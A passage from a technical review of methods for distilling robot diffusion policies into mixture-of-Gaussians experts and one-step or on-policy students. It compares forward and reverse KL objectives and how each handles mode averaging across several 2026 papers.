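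Zhou and colleagues report that across nine simulated tasks, the mixture performed about as well as the diffusion policy and covered the same modes. They also found that some diffusion policies already did well with a single denoising step, which weakens the case for distilling them just for speed. The mixture also gives an exact probability for every action, so an engineer can check how likely it is to do something rare. But it can only be as varied as its teacher. If the diffusion policy has lost one way of turning the block on Push-T, its score won't guide any of the mixture's experts there.

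*CoRDE* (2026) builds on this method but keeps diffusion policies as the experts and chooses among them using concepts from the task as well as the robot's behavior. In *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026), a single expert could complete a whole task but did worse than all five together. Such experts combine to do a task, so they don't correspond exactly to different ways of doing it.

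### One-step policies and the direction that disappears

Other researchers distill diffusion policies into networks that turn noise into an action in one step. *1Step-WAM* (2026) lists One-Step Diffusion Policy as an application of distribution matching, a technique from image generation that minimizes an approximate reverse KL. The gradient of this objective is the difference between the student's score and the teacher's. The score of a one-step network has no formula, so the method must train a second diffusion model on the student's outputs. This isn't necessary for a mixture of Gaussians, whose score can be computed directly.

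*One-Step Flow Policy* (2026) contrasts this technique with consistency policies, which train a network to jump to the end of the teacher's denoising path and are more likely to average across modes when the actions have many. This is the usual argument for reverse KL, but the two methods also differ in training procedure.

A newer approach, on-policy distillation, compares student and teacher at each denoising step along the student's own path. *FastOPD* (2026) describes its objective as a reverse KL. Each step is a Gaussian, and the student and teacher use the same variance σ², so

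KL(student step || teacher step) = ‖μ_student − μ_teacher‖² / (2σ²)

where μ is the mean of the step. Swapping student and teacher leaves this formula unchanged. Within a step, forward and reverse KL are therefore the same, and the objective is a reverse KL only because the student generates the path. A student that always steers right still pays for it, at the noise levels where the teacher's samples would have split into left and right. Its total loss over the path is at least log 2, by the data-processing inequality.

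Comparing every step is slow, so *FastOPD* trains on one point per path. *VLA-MOPD* (2026) combines several teachers into one vision-language-action model, a robot policy that follows written instructions. Its sampler adds no noise, and the KL divergence between two different noiseless steps is infinite, so it minimizes the squared distance between the steps' means instead. This loss is still computed along the student's own path, but it is not a KL divergence in either direction.

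*Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies reverse KL to a robot planner that writes text and calls tools, so the loss is computed from token probabilities, as in language-model distillation. Each kind of robot has its own specialist teacher, so the student does not have to average conflicting teacher outputs for the same situation. Failed attempts produce far more tokens than successful ones because the planner keeps checking its cameras and retrying. The method therefore averages the loss within each attempt before combining attempts. Otherwise, the longest failures would dominate training.
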